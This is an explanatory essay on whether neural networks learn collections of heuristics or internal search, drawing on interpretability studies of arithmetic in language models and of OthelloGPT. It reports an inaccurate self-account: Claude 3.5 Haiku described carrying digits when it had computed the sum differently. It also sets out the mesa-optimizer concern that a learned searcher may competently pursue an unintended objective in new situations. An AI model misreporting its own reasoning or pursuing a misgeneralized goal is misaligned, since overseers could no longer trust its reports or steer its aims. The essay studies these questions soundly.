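# Bags of heuristics or internal optimizers: what neural networks learn

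## The two accounts and what each predicts

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training usually sets these weights by gradient descent, which runs the network on many examples, scores its outputs, and nudges each weight in the direction that would have improved the score. The resulting network may add numbers, play chess or write software, though nobody involved has written down the method it uses.

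Researchers have two broad accounts of the method a neural network tends to learn. On one account, training accumulates a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules with no single procedure underlying them. Each rule responds to a narrow pattern in the input and pushes the output towards certain answers. On the other account, training sometimes produces a network that itself searches. It generates candidate actions or plans, scores them against an objective represented inside it, and outputs the best.

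The difference matters most in situations unlike those of training. A bag of rules should fail wherever no rule fits. A network that searches may stay competent in unfamiliar situations, but if its internal objective differs from the one its designers intended, it will use that competence to pursue the wrong objective.

### How a network computes, and how researchers look inside

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple function (often one that turns negative values into zero) and passes the result on. One run through all the layers, from input to output, is called a forward pass. A feed-forward network has a fixed number of layers, so it takes the same number of steps on an easy question as on a hard one. A recurrent network feeds its own activity back in at the next step, so it can take more steps on a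 problem.

At the end of the pass, the network gives each possible output a score, called a logit. An output's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of its logit, so an answer whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as probable. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, every layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. The logits are computed from that total, so contributions from different parts of the network roughly add up. Ten neurons that each raise the right answer's logit by 0.2 have the same effect as one neuron that raises it by 2, which is why many weak rules together can give one answer a high probability.

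Researchers mainly use three tools to find out which parts of a network matter. Ablation switches a part off, for instance by setting its activity to zero, and measures how the output changes. It can mislead because the damaged network then runs on activity unlike anything it had in training. Activation patching replaces a part's activity with its activity on another input. If a researcher runs a model on a sentence about Paris, copies in one layer's activity from a sentence about Rome, and sees the answer change from France to Italy, that layer's activity carries the identity of the city. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some piece of information from the network's activity. Probes are popular and take little compute, but a successful one shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it.

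### What counts as an optimizer

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the vocabulary of the searching account. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Gradient descent meets this definition because it searches through possible weights. It is the base optimizer, and the measure it improves is the base objective. If the network it produces also meets the definition, that network is a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word the paper gives as the opposite of *meta*), and the objective it uses internally is the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever objective happened to produce good scores in training, and no programmer specifies it.

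The definition depends on what happens inside a system, so good results alone do not satisfy it. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search. Its designer did the searching. Hubinger and colleagues make the same distinction in biology. Evolution selects organisms for reproductive fitness, and most of them, such as plants, only carry out heuristics that evolution selected in advance. Humans also pursue goals by optimizing in their own brains. This lets them do things with no precedent in their evolutionary past, such as building computers, and also lets them decide not to have children, which sharply reduces their reproductive fitness. Hubinger and colleagues offer this as an analogy and do not expect it to survive close scrutiny.

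The forum post *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* points out that the definition of a mesa-optimizer, read literally, would exclude humans, the standard example, because most human optimization is implicit. This is awkward for the definition, but some networks might still satisfy it.

### The maze with red doors

The same 2019 paper contains an example that separates the accounts well. An agent trains on mazes in which every door is red, and it scores 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. An objective that gives 1 for reaching anything red would produce the same scores in these mazes, so training cannot distinguish the two objectives. The agent is then put in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. Hubinger and colleagues allow that it might head for a blue door, head for the red objects, or fail altogether.

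One possible mechanism is a set of rules. Red ahead raises the logit for "forward", red on the left raises the logit for "turn left", and a wall ahead raises the logits for both turns. In training, these rules together find the door fairly well. In the new maze, the rules for red also respond to a red brick, so the agent walks up to one in open view. If the brick is behind a pane of glass and the only route to it begins by leading away, the rules conflict. One favours moving towards the brick and another favours turning away from the glass, so the agent may go back and forth or wander off.

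A searching agent instead generates possible routes, predicts where each one ends, scores the endings and takes the best route. If its internal score counts red things, it will turn away from the brick, walk past the blue door and go around the glass to reach its target. If its internal score counts doors, it will go to the blue door regardless of the brick.

| Agent | Red door, as in training | Blue door, red brick in open view | Blue door, red brick behind glass |
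|---|---|---|---|
| Rules tied to red | Reaches the door | Walks to the brick | Dithers or wanders |
| Search, scoring red things | Reaches the door | Walks to the brick | Takes the detour to the brick |
| Search, scoring doors | Reaches the door | Walks to the blue door | Walks to the blue door |

When the brick is in open view, the rule-follower and the agent that searches for red things behave identically. Changing the colour of the doors shows what the behaviour depends on, but very little about how the agent produces it. The detour is a better test but isn't decisive, because an agent trained on mazes full of detours could have learned rules for them. Telling the two agents apart conclusively requires examining the network's internal computations.

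### Reasons to expect search

Why would training produce a searcher in the first place? Hubinger and colleagues start from variety. Heuristics have to work across everything the network will meet, whereas search can work out the best action for the case at hand, including cases that never came up in training. They put this into a simple model. Let an environment contain N kinds of situation, each needing a completely different policy. Training supplies P bits of optimization, where one bit cuts the space of remaining policies in half. Building a network that can perform x bits of optimization for itself, at run time, uses up f(x) of those bits. Training spends the rest on tuning heuristics, and has to spread it over all N situations. Each situation then receives a total of

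(P − f(x)) / N + x

and the model assumes that training finds the x that makes this total largest.

As an invented example, suppose P is 1,000 and building a searcher that contributes x = 20 bits uses f(x) = 400 of it. With 10 kinds of situation, pure heuristics supply 1,000 / 10 = 100 bits for each kind, while the searcher and the remaining heuristics supply 600 / 10 + 20 = 80, so pure heuristics do better. With 100 kinds, the figures are 10 and 26, so search does better. The break-even point is N = f(x) / x, here 20, which does not depend on P as long as P covers the amount needed to build the searcher. In this model, then, more variety would shift the advantage to search, but more training alone would not.

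*Risks from Learned Optimization* calls this a toy model, and its result depends mostly on the assumption that each situation needs its own policy. If one rule serves in a thousand situations, dividing by N greatly understates its value. A reader of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the 2019 forum version of this part of the paper, made much the same point using the language model GPT-2, which handled many tasks with a single policy of predicting text. Another reader objected to the assumption that the effort needed to build a searcher does not depend on the environment, since good search depends heavily on knowledge of the domain. One of the paper's authors agreed that the independence could only be approximate.

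The paper's other main argument is about compression. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and a very short search procedure can produce very complicated behaviour. For example, writing down every turn through one long maze takes far more space than writing down a general method for solving mazes. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that if training favoured simplicity strongly enough, a network trained on a single maze might learn to solve all mazes.

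The weak point of the compression argument is what "simple" means. A short program can take a long time to run, and a network has a limited number of steps. According to the paper itself, a penalty on running time would favour heuristics worked out in advance. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) goes much further, arguing that modern training fixes the amount of computation and does not select strongly for short descriptions, so the compression argument loses most of its force. It adds that evolution had to encode its designs in a small genome, while today's networks have far more weights than they need. The alignment researcher John Wentworth replied with two further arguments for search, based on the existence of general-purpose heuristics and on the recursive structure of search. Compression still looks like the weaker of the paper's two main arguments.

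Some tasks also seem to require planning. Simple rules can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so training need not produce a network that searches. Chess and Go have far too many positions for simple rules to suffice, and the strongest systems known when *Risks from Learned Optimization* was written relied on Monte Carlo tree search, a hand-written procedure that explores possible continuations using a network's judgements. The paper suggests that a network that had to play good chess without this procedure would plausibly have to learn something like tree search. Recurrence should make this easier, because the network can store intermediate results and return to them. Training on human behaviour might also help, since a network that predicts people who plan could reuse the same machinery to plan.

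### Whether heuristics suffice

A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* soon disputed the chess argument, claiming that "just heuristics" could reach any level of performance, even if adding hand-written search would improve it further. The commenter argued that AlphaZero, the game-playing system the authors had in mind, would play very well without its tree search, and better still with a bigger network and more training. AlphaZero could also search using the exact rules of the game. The systems that learned the video games Dota and StarCraft did not search this way, and training seemed to do most of the optimizing for them. One of the paper's authors estimated that AlphaZero without its tree search played at about International Master level, which is strong but not superhuman, and added that nobody knew how much search the network was already doing internally.

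Another commenter gave a counterexample. Two players start with an empty string. On each turn, a player appends A or B, and the string is then replaced by its SHA-256 hash, a scrambled code that changes unpredictably with any change to the input. After ten turns, the first player wins if the first bit of the string is 1. Nothing in a position indicates who is winning, so a heuristic has no pattern to use. A network could memorize this game because it always starts the same way, so the commenter also offered a one-player version with a random starting string. The player's ten choices lead to 1,024 possible endings, and about half are wins. Trying them all is practically certain to find a win, while choosing without looking ahead wins about half the time.

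The defender of heuristics accepted the example and restricted the claim to "realistic" tasks, but admitted to having no definition of them. This weakens the claim, because it is hard to refute while nobody can say which tasks are realistic. But the game is also weak evidence for internal optimizers. A network would have to compute SHA-256 internally many times to search the game, and the example gives no reason to think training would find a way to do that. The example shows that search helps on some tasks, but it doesn't show what training produces on the tasks people care about.

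The more lasting objection from the same thread concerns goals. The defender of heuristics suggested that capable systems might have broad abilities that carry over to new domains and still not divide into "two clean parts", an objective and the capabilities that serve it. Such a system would have no single obvious objective to pursue in unfamiliar situations. The defender gave the example of a person who sets out to have a family and later decides that a life of public service is more fulfilling. The defender also suspected, without being sure, that this messier arrangement would be more efficient, but did not claim it would be safer.

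Hubinger and colleagues had allowed for this. In a footnote, they concede that they only assume search gives a system enough structure to have coherent objectives, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. The footnote matters because their ultimate concern is a system that pushes steadily towards some unsafe outcome. Rohin Shah, who writes the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research in the field, thought it very unlikely that most powerful AI systems would be optimizers in the paper's sense, but he still expected systems whose abilities carry over to new situations while their objective does not. In his summary of the debate, he described a small feed-forward network with no explicit search that learned, in a game with chests and keys, to go to the nearest key. Its outward behavior was equivalent to that of a system that maximizes keys.

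### A messy stack of heuristics

Hobbhahn and Peigné (2023), in *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, take a position between the two accounts. They expect networks to use a complicated stack of heuristics that includes elements of search but doesn't run a clean search procedure. They compare this to a chess grandmaster with one second to choose a move. The grandmaster has no time to calculate variations and relies on intuition formed by years of calculating them, so the move approximates the result of a search without one taking place.

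Hobbhahn and Peigné argue mainly from architecture. Tree search repeats one operation many times, but a feed-forward network cannot reuse a layer, so it would need a new copy of the operation for each repetition, which wastes space. A network with n layers would probably play worse if it used them for n steps of tree search than if it filled them with good heuristics. Limited search remains possible, because early layers could represent the results of a few candidate moves in the residual stream and later layers could evaluate them. As supporting evidence, they cite AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing predecessor of AlphaZero, which had a rating of 3,055 without tree search, above the best human players by their account. They add that this could reflect either simulated moves inside the network or heuristics that approximate search, so it does not help to choose between the accounts.

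The paper acknowledges that its whole argument would need rethinking for networks with more recurrence. A language model that reasons step by step in writing is also not bound by the limit of a single forward pass, because each word it produces becomes input for the next.

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicts how trained networks will solve the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that stays under a weight limit. Textbook solutions either branch recursively on each item or fill in a table of best values for every smaller limit. The post predicts that networks will learn neither method and will instead use heuristics with some features of optimization. It predicts the same for mazes and chess. It also expects a general language model to use different circuits for chess and Go, although one search algorithm could in principle handle both. Finally, it expects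 search-like abilities to grow gradually from one model to the next, with no moment at which a network becomes an optimizer.

One reader who disagreed expected a network to learn the table method for knapsack problems if it had more layers than the maximum weight. The person who replied conceded that finding this method in a trained network would change their view of mesa-optimization quite a bit. Another dissenting reader listed papers suggesting that transformers carry out gradient descent internally when they learn a new function from examples in their input. After someone doubted that the papers were conclusive, a further comment gave details in their defense. In one experiment, a 12-layer transformer did about as well as a small network trained with 5,000 steps of gradient descent on the same examples. In another, which used linear functions, researchers trained a probe to read the function's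 true coefficients from the residual stream. The probe appeared to work better in later layers, as it should if the transformer refines an estimate step by step. This result is suggestive, but the probe cannot show that the transformer uses the estimate, and improving one estimate is not the same as comparing alternative plans.

### Three separate questions

Much of this argument combines questions that can be answered independently, and evidence from real networks is easier to judge when we consider each question separately.

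*Does the network use many rules or one algorithm?* An algorithm here is a single procedure with a short description that works for every input of a given kind. Schoolbook addition is an algorithm, but it involves no search and no goal, so finding an algorithm inside a network does not show that the network contains an optimizer. Arithmetic in language models is a good test case because researchers already know what a general method would look like.

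To show that a network searches over scored options, researchers need evidence that it represents alternatives internally, that something inside it scores them, and that changing the scores changes the output. Strong play is not enough, because a grandmaster can play well with only one second to search. By Hobbhahn and Peigné's reasoning, a recurrent network, such as one trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, is a more promising place to look than a feed-forward one.

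*Does the network steadily pursue one aim?* The network that went to the nearest key apparently did so without searching. A network could also search without having a steady aim, if it scored its options by different criteria in different situations. To test for a steady aim, researchers have to observe the network in many altered situations, such as with the doors repainted or the direct route blocked, and check whether the same objective explains its behavior in all of them.

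## How language models do arithmetic

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined four language models and concluded that they do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics, rather than by memorizing answers from their training data or following a general procedure like column subtraction. A child who has learned column subtraction finds 226 − 68 by starting at the right, borrowing where necessary and moving left one column at a time, and the same short procedure works for any two numbers.

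Nikankin and colleagues tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and the versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, without any extra training on arithmetic. Each model had to complete prompts such as "226 - 68 =" immediately, without writing out its working. The prompts covered all four basic operations and used only numbers that the model reads as a single token, the unit of text a language model processes. Llama 3 has a separate token for every whole number below 1,000, so it reads 226 as one symbol, with no separate digits to line up in columns. Most of the figures below come from Llama3-8B, and they report similar results for the other three models.

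### Finding the circuit

A transformer's working parts are attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which contain the neurons. To find the parts that matter for 226 − 68, the researchers used activation patching, replacing one part's activity at a time with its activity on an unrelated prompt such as "21 + 17 =". A part matters if the swap makes the correct answer, 158, less probable or the unrelated prompt's answer, 38, more probable. They averaged this effect over 100 prompts per operation that the model answered correctly.

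The first MLP layer adds numerical features to each number, such as whether it is greater than 100 or ends in 8. A few attention heads then copy this information to the last position, the equals sign. One head copies the first number, another the operation and a third the second number. The MLP layers in the second half of the network then use this information to produce the answer. Probes could reliably recover the answer only at the last position, from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

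These parts form a circuit, the subset of a network that carries out a given task. To check that they had found the right one, the researchers replaced everything outside it with its average activity over all the arithmetic prompts. They then computed the circuit's faithfulness:

F = (NL(circuit) − NL(nothing)) / (NL(model) − NL(nothing))

NL is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any answer. It equals 1 for the intact model, because the model answers these prompts correctly. NL(nothing) is the value when every part is replaced by its average. If that were 0.50 and the circuit alone reached 0.98, faithfulness would be (0.98 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.96.

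The actual average across the four operations was also 0.96, but the measure is only a proxy for accuracy. In the invented example, the circuit would give a wrong answer because the correct answer's logit is 2% below the top one.

### How a neuron becomes a rule

Only a few neurons in each MLP layer matter for arithmetic. Keeping just the 200 most important neurons in each of the later layers, about 1.5% of the layer, preserves high faithfulness. This amounts to 3,200 neurons per operation across 16 layers, and roughly 45% of each operation's important neurons are unique to it.

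Each neuron has a trigger and an output, which together make a heuristic. The trigger is the set of prompts that make the neuron active, which the researchers mapped by running the model on every pair of numbers in a range. The output is a fixed vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream, scaled by its activity. Converting this vector into logits shows which answers it makes more likely. For example, neuron 12439 in layer 24 is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and its output raises the logits of numbers in that range.

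Other neurons respond to a remainder (for example, when the result is odd), to a pattern of digits (for example, a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place), or to two equal numbers, which in subtraction favours the answer 0. Some respond to only one of the two numbers, and their outputs often supply features for later layers instead of favouring particular answers.

None of these rules can identify 158 alone, but their effects on the logits add up. In the invented example below, each of three rules adds 2 to the logit of every answer that fits it.

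| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder 2 when divided by 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | +2 | +2 | +2 | 6 |
| 168 | +2 | +2 | 0 | 4 |
| 161 | +2 | 0 | +2 | 4 |
| 148 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 2 |

The answer 158 scores at least 2 higher than any other number, which makes it at least about 7.4 times as probable as any of them. Because many numbers tie for second place, three rules of this strength would not make the model confident, but the real circuit has many more rules.

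### Removing the rules

An automatic procedure compared each neuron with a list of heuristics that the researchers had drawn up from activity maps. A neuron matched a heuristic if the heuristic predicted at least 60% of the prompts that activated the neuron most strongly. Of the top neurons, 91% matched at least one heuristic. The list includes many ranges, remainders and digit patterns, so some matches may be loose, and the experiments that switch neurons off are better evidence.

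In one experiment, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of a single heuristic type. Accuracy on prompts that fit the type fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, and it fell less on other prompts. The model still got most answers right because several other heuristic types supported each answer. Some neurons also fail to respond to prompts that should trigger them, so removing them lowers accuracy less than expected.

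In a second experiment, the researchers chose which neurons to switch off separately for each prompt. They used only the two numbers and the correct answer to work out which heuristics should apply, then switched off the neurons that best matched those heuristics. Accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons from heuristics that did not apply. This is the paper's strongest result, because the researchers could use the labels to predict in advance which neurons mattered for a given sum.

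The researchers also tested whether the model makes mistakes because too few rules apply to some prompts. They compared 50 prompts it got wrong with 50 it got right, and found that the prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons on average. But those neurons' combined push towards the correct answer was slightly weaker. The comparison leaves out how strongly the same neurons pushed towards wrong answers.

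Pythia's developers published copies of the model from throughout its training, so the team could also check whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier method. The team examined Pythia-6.9B every 10,000 steps, from step 23,000, the first copy with good arithmetic, to the end at step 143,000. The final heuristics appeared gradually, and neurons that survived to the end accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution at each stage. Switching off 25 matching neurons per layer cut accuracy to nearly zero in every copy. The team found no sign of a different mechanism in these copies, but one could have existed before step 23,000.

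The paper acknowledges two limits. People defined the heuristic types, so the analysis may impose human categories on the network. All four models also read several digits as one token, so they don't receive the separate digits that column arithmetic needs. A model that reads digits separately might learn a different method.

### Numbers on circles

Almost two years before the bag-of-heuristics result, *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2023) described a clean algorithm for addition in much smaller networks. These were one-layer transformers trained only on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. With a modulus of 12, for instance, 9 + 5 = 2.

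The method places each number on a circle. With modulus n, the number a sits at angle A = 2πa/n and b at angle B = 2πb/n. Adding b means turning by a further angle B. The network stores angles as cosines and sines, so it can find the new position from the identities

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The result is correct for every pair of numbers and wraps around automatically, so this is an algorithm in the full sense. Using several circles that turn at different speeds makes the answer easier to pick out.

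*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) confirmed the pattern in new small models. It reports that five such wave components, plus the average activity, were necessary and sufficient to preserve a model's solution.

Small networks can also reach their solution suddenly, whereas Pythia's heuristics built up gradually. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes "grokking", in which a network seems only to memorize its training examples for a long time and then abruptly starts to answer new ones correctly.

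In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argued that ordinary language models use this method too. Nikankin and colleagues had already studied two of their three models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and a close relative of the third, Llama3.1-8B. On sums of two numbers below 100, GPT-J scored 80.5%, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" reports that GPT-J's activity for a number a is well described by nine quantities. One is a itself, and the others are a cosine and a sine for each of four circles, on which the numbers repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. The circle of period 2 separates odd from even, and the circle of period 10 gives the last digit. Together, the straight line traced by a and the circles form a helix. When this nine-part approximation was substituted for the real activity, it did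 nearly as much to restore the right answer.

In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers being added to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and MLP layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark show that the helix for a + b appears, but they could not isolate the crucial step, the computation that produces it from the helices for a and b. They suspect the model uses the identities above, but say this method may be one of several working together. For integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, the helix also captured less of what the model uses than a general-purpose summary of the activity with the same number of dimensions.

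### Rough size and last digit

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024, adds in a way that resembles both accounts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how it computes 36 + 59 by building a more readable substitute for the network and following which features activate which others. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, combining "near 36" with "near 60" to get "near 92". The other finds the last digit, combining "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" to get "ends in 5", like a memorized entry in an addition table. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer without either having to carry a 1.

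When asked how it found the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Its explanation reproduced what people write about addition and did not match the computation it had used.

The model also uses the memorized entries outside written sums. In a journal citation with volume number 36, the "6 plus 9" feature helped the model predict the year 1995, because the journal's first volume appeared in 1960 and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature to predict the year, though Lindsey and colleagues say the method gives satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

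### One mechanism at two levels

These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. A rule for results ending in 8 applies to every tenth number, and each position on the circle of period 10 also recurs every ten numbers. A rule for even results matches the circle of period 2, and rules for a result's rough size match the straight line and the largest circle. A neuron that responds to one of these circles will therefore look like a heuristic when researchers plot its activity against pairs of numbers.

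*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence for this in Llama-3.1-8B. When asked a question such as "what month is six months after August?", the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February, although it could have worked on a circle of twelve months. When the researchers copied activity from the month question into an ordinary sum, the model tended to output 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month.

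Just 28 neurons do most of the adding in layer 18. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer's MLP left it at 86%. The 28 fall into separate groups, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Individually, they look like heuristics. For example, one is active when an even and an odd number make an odd sum. But within each group, the neurons' outputs add up to an arrow that points to the correct place on that group's circle. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the same work from the company where several of the researchers are based, gives the example of 17, which sits at 1 on the circle of period 2, at 2 on that of period 5 and at 7 on that of period 10.

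This may also explain many of the heuristics found in late layers. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 is in layer 24. If layer 18 has already represented the result as positions on circles, the later neuron only has to translate it into answers. GPT-J's two stages are consistent with this. The comparison is indirect, since the 150-to-180 neuron handles subtraction in a slightly earlier Llama, but it suggests that a catalogue of heuristics can mix neurons that compute an answer with neurons that read it out.

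Nikankin and colleagues regard wave-like features as only part of a larger mechanism, and they may well be right about multiplication and division, because none of these studies found a clean algorithm for either. To steer Llama-3.1-8B's answers, the researchers had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size, which Goodfire concedes leaves the story "compelling, but incomplete". *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes what the single word "addition" covers as "an interacting plurality".

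For addition, the best interpretation is that the papers describe largely the same mechanism, some in terms of individual neurons and others in terms of what groups of neurons compute together. If so, "without algorithms" is too strong for addition, though whether coordinated rules count as an algorithm is a separate question.

### When the model reads one digit at a time

Later work on longer numbers is relevant to the worry about tokens. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B add three 10-digit numbers and write the sum digit by digit from the left. This order is awkward because each digit can depend on a carry from digits to its right, which the model has not yet written.

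One proposal is that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11. The carry into the hundreds column is therefore estimated as 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51, which rounds down to 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, so the first digit of the answer is 6. If the true value is close to a whole number, say 1.98, a little noise can push the estimate past that number and make the digit wrong by one. The model's errors did cluster where the true value was close to a whole number.

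This is closer to column addition than anything in the single-token models, since it has column sums and a carry, although the model estimates the carry instead of computing it exactly. Much of the evidence also comes from probes and maps of the final layer, which are better at showing what information is present there than how the model computes it.

### The same sum in symbols, words and code

A model may solve a multiplication in one format and fail it in another. Llama-3-8B answered 75.4% of one set of multiplications correctly when they were written as symbols, 96.9% as Python code and 65.3% as word problems. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) asked whether models use different neurons for different formats. In three Llama models, they found the most important neurons for each format separately and kept those common to all three formats.

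Keeping only the shared neurons in the later layers, with the earlier layers and attention heads intact, preserved nearly all of the signal for the correct answer, and removing them destroyed much of it. For problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85% in multiplication, with less consistent results in division. Copying the activity of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

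Naganna and colleagues conclude that failures come from the wrong activity in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. The transfer test is weaker evidence for this than it looks from the numbers, because late neurons in a successful run already carry the answer, and copying their activity may just copy the answer. The test does show that the formats encode answers in a compatible way. The neurons' roles vary more across formats than the set of neurons does. Only 30.6% of the shared neurons received exactly the same heuristic labels in all three formats, although the labels overlapped considerably.

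### Comparing quantities with units

A general method for deciding whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger would convert both to one unit and compare them. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, tested seven Qwen and Olmo models on questions like this. Accuracy was high when the two quantities were far apart and fell sharply when they were close.

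To find out what drives the choice, they fitted simple linear formulas to each model's preference for one answer over the other. For metric lengths in Qwen3-4B-Base, the true difference in length (on a logarithmic scale) explained 69% of the variation in preference, while a formula using only which number and which unit were larger explained 82%. On close comparisons, the figures were 2% and 76%. In those cases, the model's preference depended mostly on these two crude cues and hardly at all on which length was greater.

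The researchers also altered the model's internal activity. They steered the answer more reliably by changing the parts that represent the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units than by changing the parts that represent each full quantity. This supports the claim that the model handles numbers and units separately, but it does not show that the model uses heuristics, because adding the two exact logarithmic differences would always give the right answer. The evidence for heuristics is how well the crude cues predict the model's mistakes, and Sasaki and colleagues accept that other explanations remain possible.

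Arithmetic of this kind needs no search and no goal, so all these results are evidence only about whether networks use many rules or one algorithm.

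## When many small rules amount to an algorithm

The neurons that do addition in Llama look like separate rules when researchers study them one at a time, but like a single method when they study them in groups. The same ambiguity arises in OthelloGPT, a small transformer that learned the board game Othello, but it is easier to investigate there because researchers can compare the network with the game's complete rules.

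Othello players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal if it traps an unbroken straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. OthelloGPT, which has 8 layers and about 25 million weights, was trained to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares. Because the moves were random, it had to learn which moves are legal but not which are good. It never received a picture of the board or the rules, but its top prediction is illegal only about once in 10,000 moves.

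### The board inside the network

Probes can decode the board from OthelloGPT's activity, classifying each square as empty, belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or belonging to the opponent ("theirs"). The probes trained in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) were right 99.4% of the time. The researchers then erased the directions in the activity that these probes used and trained new probes, which did no better than guessing. The network therefore seems to keep only one copy of the board in this form.

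Earlier researchers had edited the network's activity until the probes decoded a different board, and the network's predictions changed to moves legal on that board. This shows that the network uses the board to choose moves, but not how it works out the board or gets from the board to the legal moves.

### Rules tied to particular squares

In 2024, four researchers looked for the method and found many separate rules, each limited to a small part of the board. Their case study, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, traces one of them in detail.

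The squares A4, B4, C4 and D4 form a line running in from the edge. If the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, a neuron in layer 1 (counting from 0) pushes the model towards classifying B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". This is often right, because a disc at A4 often traps discs along that line. But the disc may have trapped others in a different direction and left B4 or C4 as "mine".

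The case study covers 50 games, and in 13 of them B4 or C4 did not end up as "theirs". In six of the 13, one of the two squares was empty and the neuron stayed inactive, as the rule requires. In the other seven, both squares were occupied, so the neuron fired and pushed the network's representation of the board in the wrong direction. Later layers corrected the error by layer 4 in all seven. The neuron does not apply the same rule to similar lines elsewhere on the board. Even in the example that led to its discovery, it explains only 20 to 25% of the change in how the network represents C4.

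The team also studied how the network gets from the board to legal moves. They listed 1,036 board patterns that make a move legal, such as an empty square followed by two of the opponent's discs and one of the player's own. They then measured how well individual neurons detect these patterns, using a score called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of a neuron's activations that occur when one of its patterns is present. Recall is the share of those patterns' occurrences in which the neuron activates. The F1 score combines the two. A neuron that never fires wrongly but misses half the cases has an F1 of 0.67, so a score above 0.99 means almost no errors of either kind. In layers 4 to 6, neurons with scores above 0.99 covered 75.2% of the patterns.

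Switching off these neurons had much less effect than the scores might suggest. In layers 3 to 6, it lowered the probability of the move in question by only 1.5% on average. This may be because several neurons support the same move, or because much of the computation happens elsewhere in the network. The team's best guess was that the network is just a bag of independent heuristics, though they could not rule out that it had also learned a single compact algorithm.

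Later work gives mixed support to their account. Jim Maar's student project, *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, looked for neurons that flip discs according to simple rules. For each move, Maar switched off all the neurons in a layer except those whose rules applied. This reproduced the layer's flips no better than switching off every neuron, except in later layers where many neurons were still on. Maar calls this "mild evidence against" the idea that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules. He adds that he tested only a narrow set of rules and may have had a bug in his code.

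Singh and colleagues, who include two of the original four researchers, had more success with legal moves. They fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to each neuron. The trees were a good fit for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. The researchers then chose a pattern that makes a move legal and switched off all the neurons whose trees responded to it. Outside the central 16 squares, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases. When a different pattern made the same move legal, this happened in only 0.76% of cases. The rules therefore affect the moves that their own patterns make legal, but the network usually still found the move without them.

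### What a parallel adding circuit looks like

A critic of the 2024 result pointed out that a correct algorithm can look like a bag of heuristics when it runs in parallel. Schoolbook addition passes a carry from column to column, so adding two 64-digit binary numbers takes 64 sequential steps. A faster circuit works out all the carries at once. For example, a carry arrives in column 6 if both digits in column 2 are 1 and columns 3, 4 and 5 each contain at least one 1. The circuit needs one such check for every pair of starting and arriving columns, which makes 2,080 for 64-digit numbers. Each check responds to a narrow pattern and looks unrelated to most of the others, but one sentence can describe all of them, and together they always produce the correct carries.

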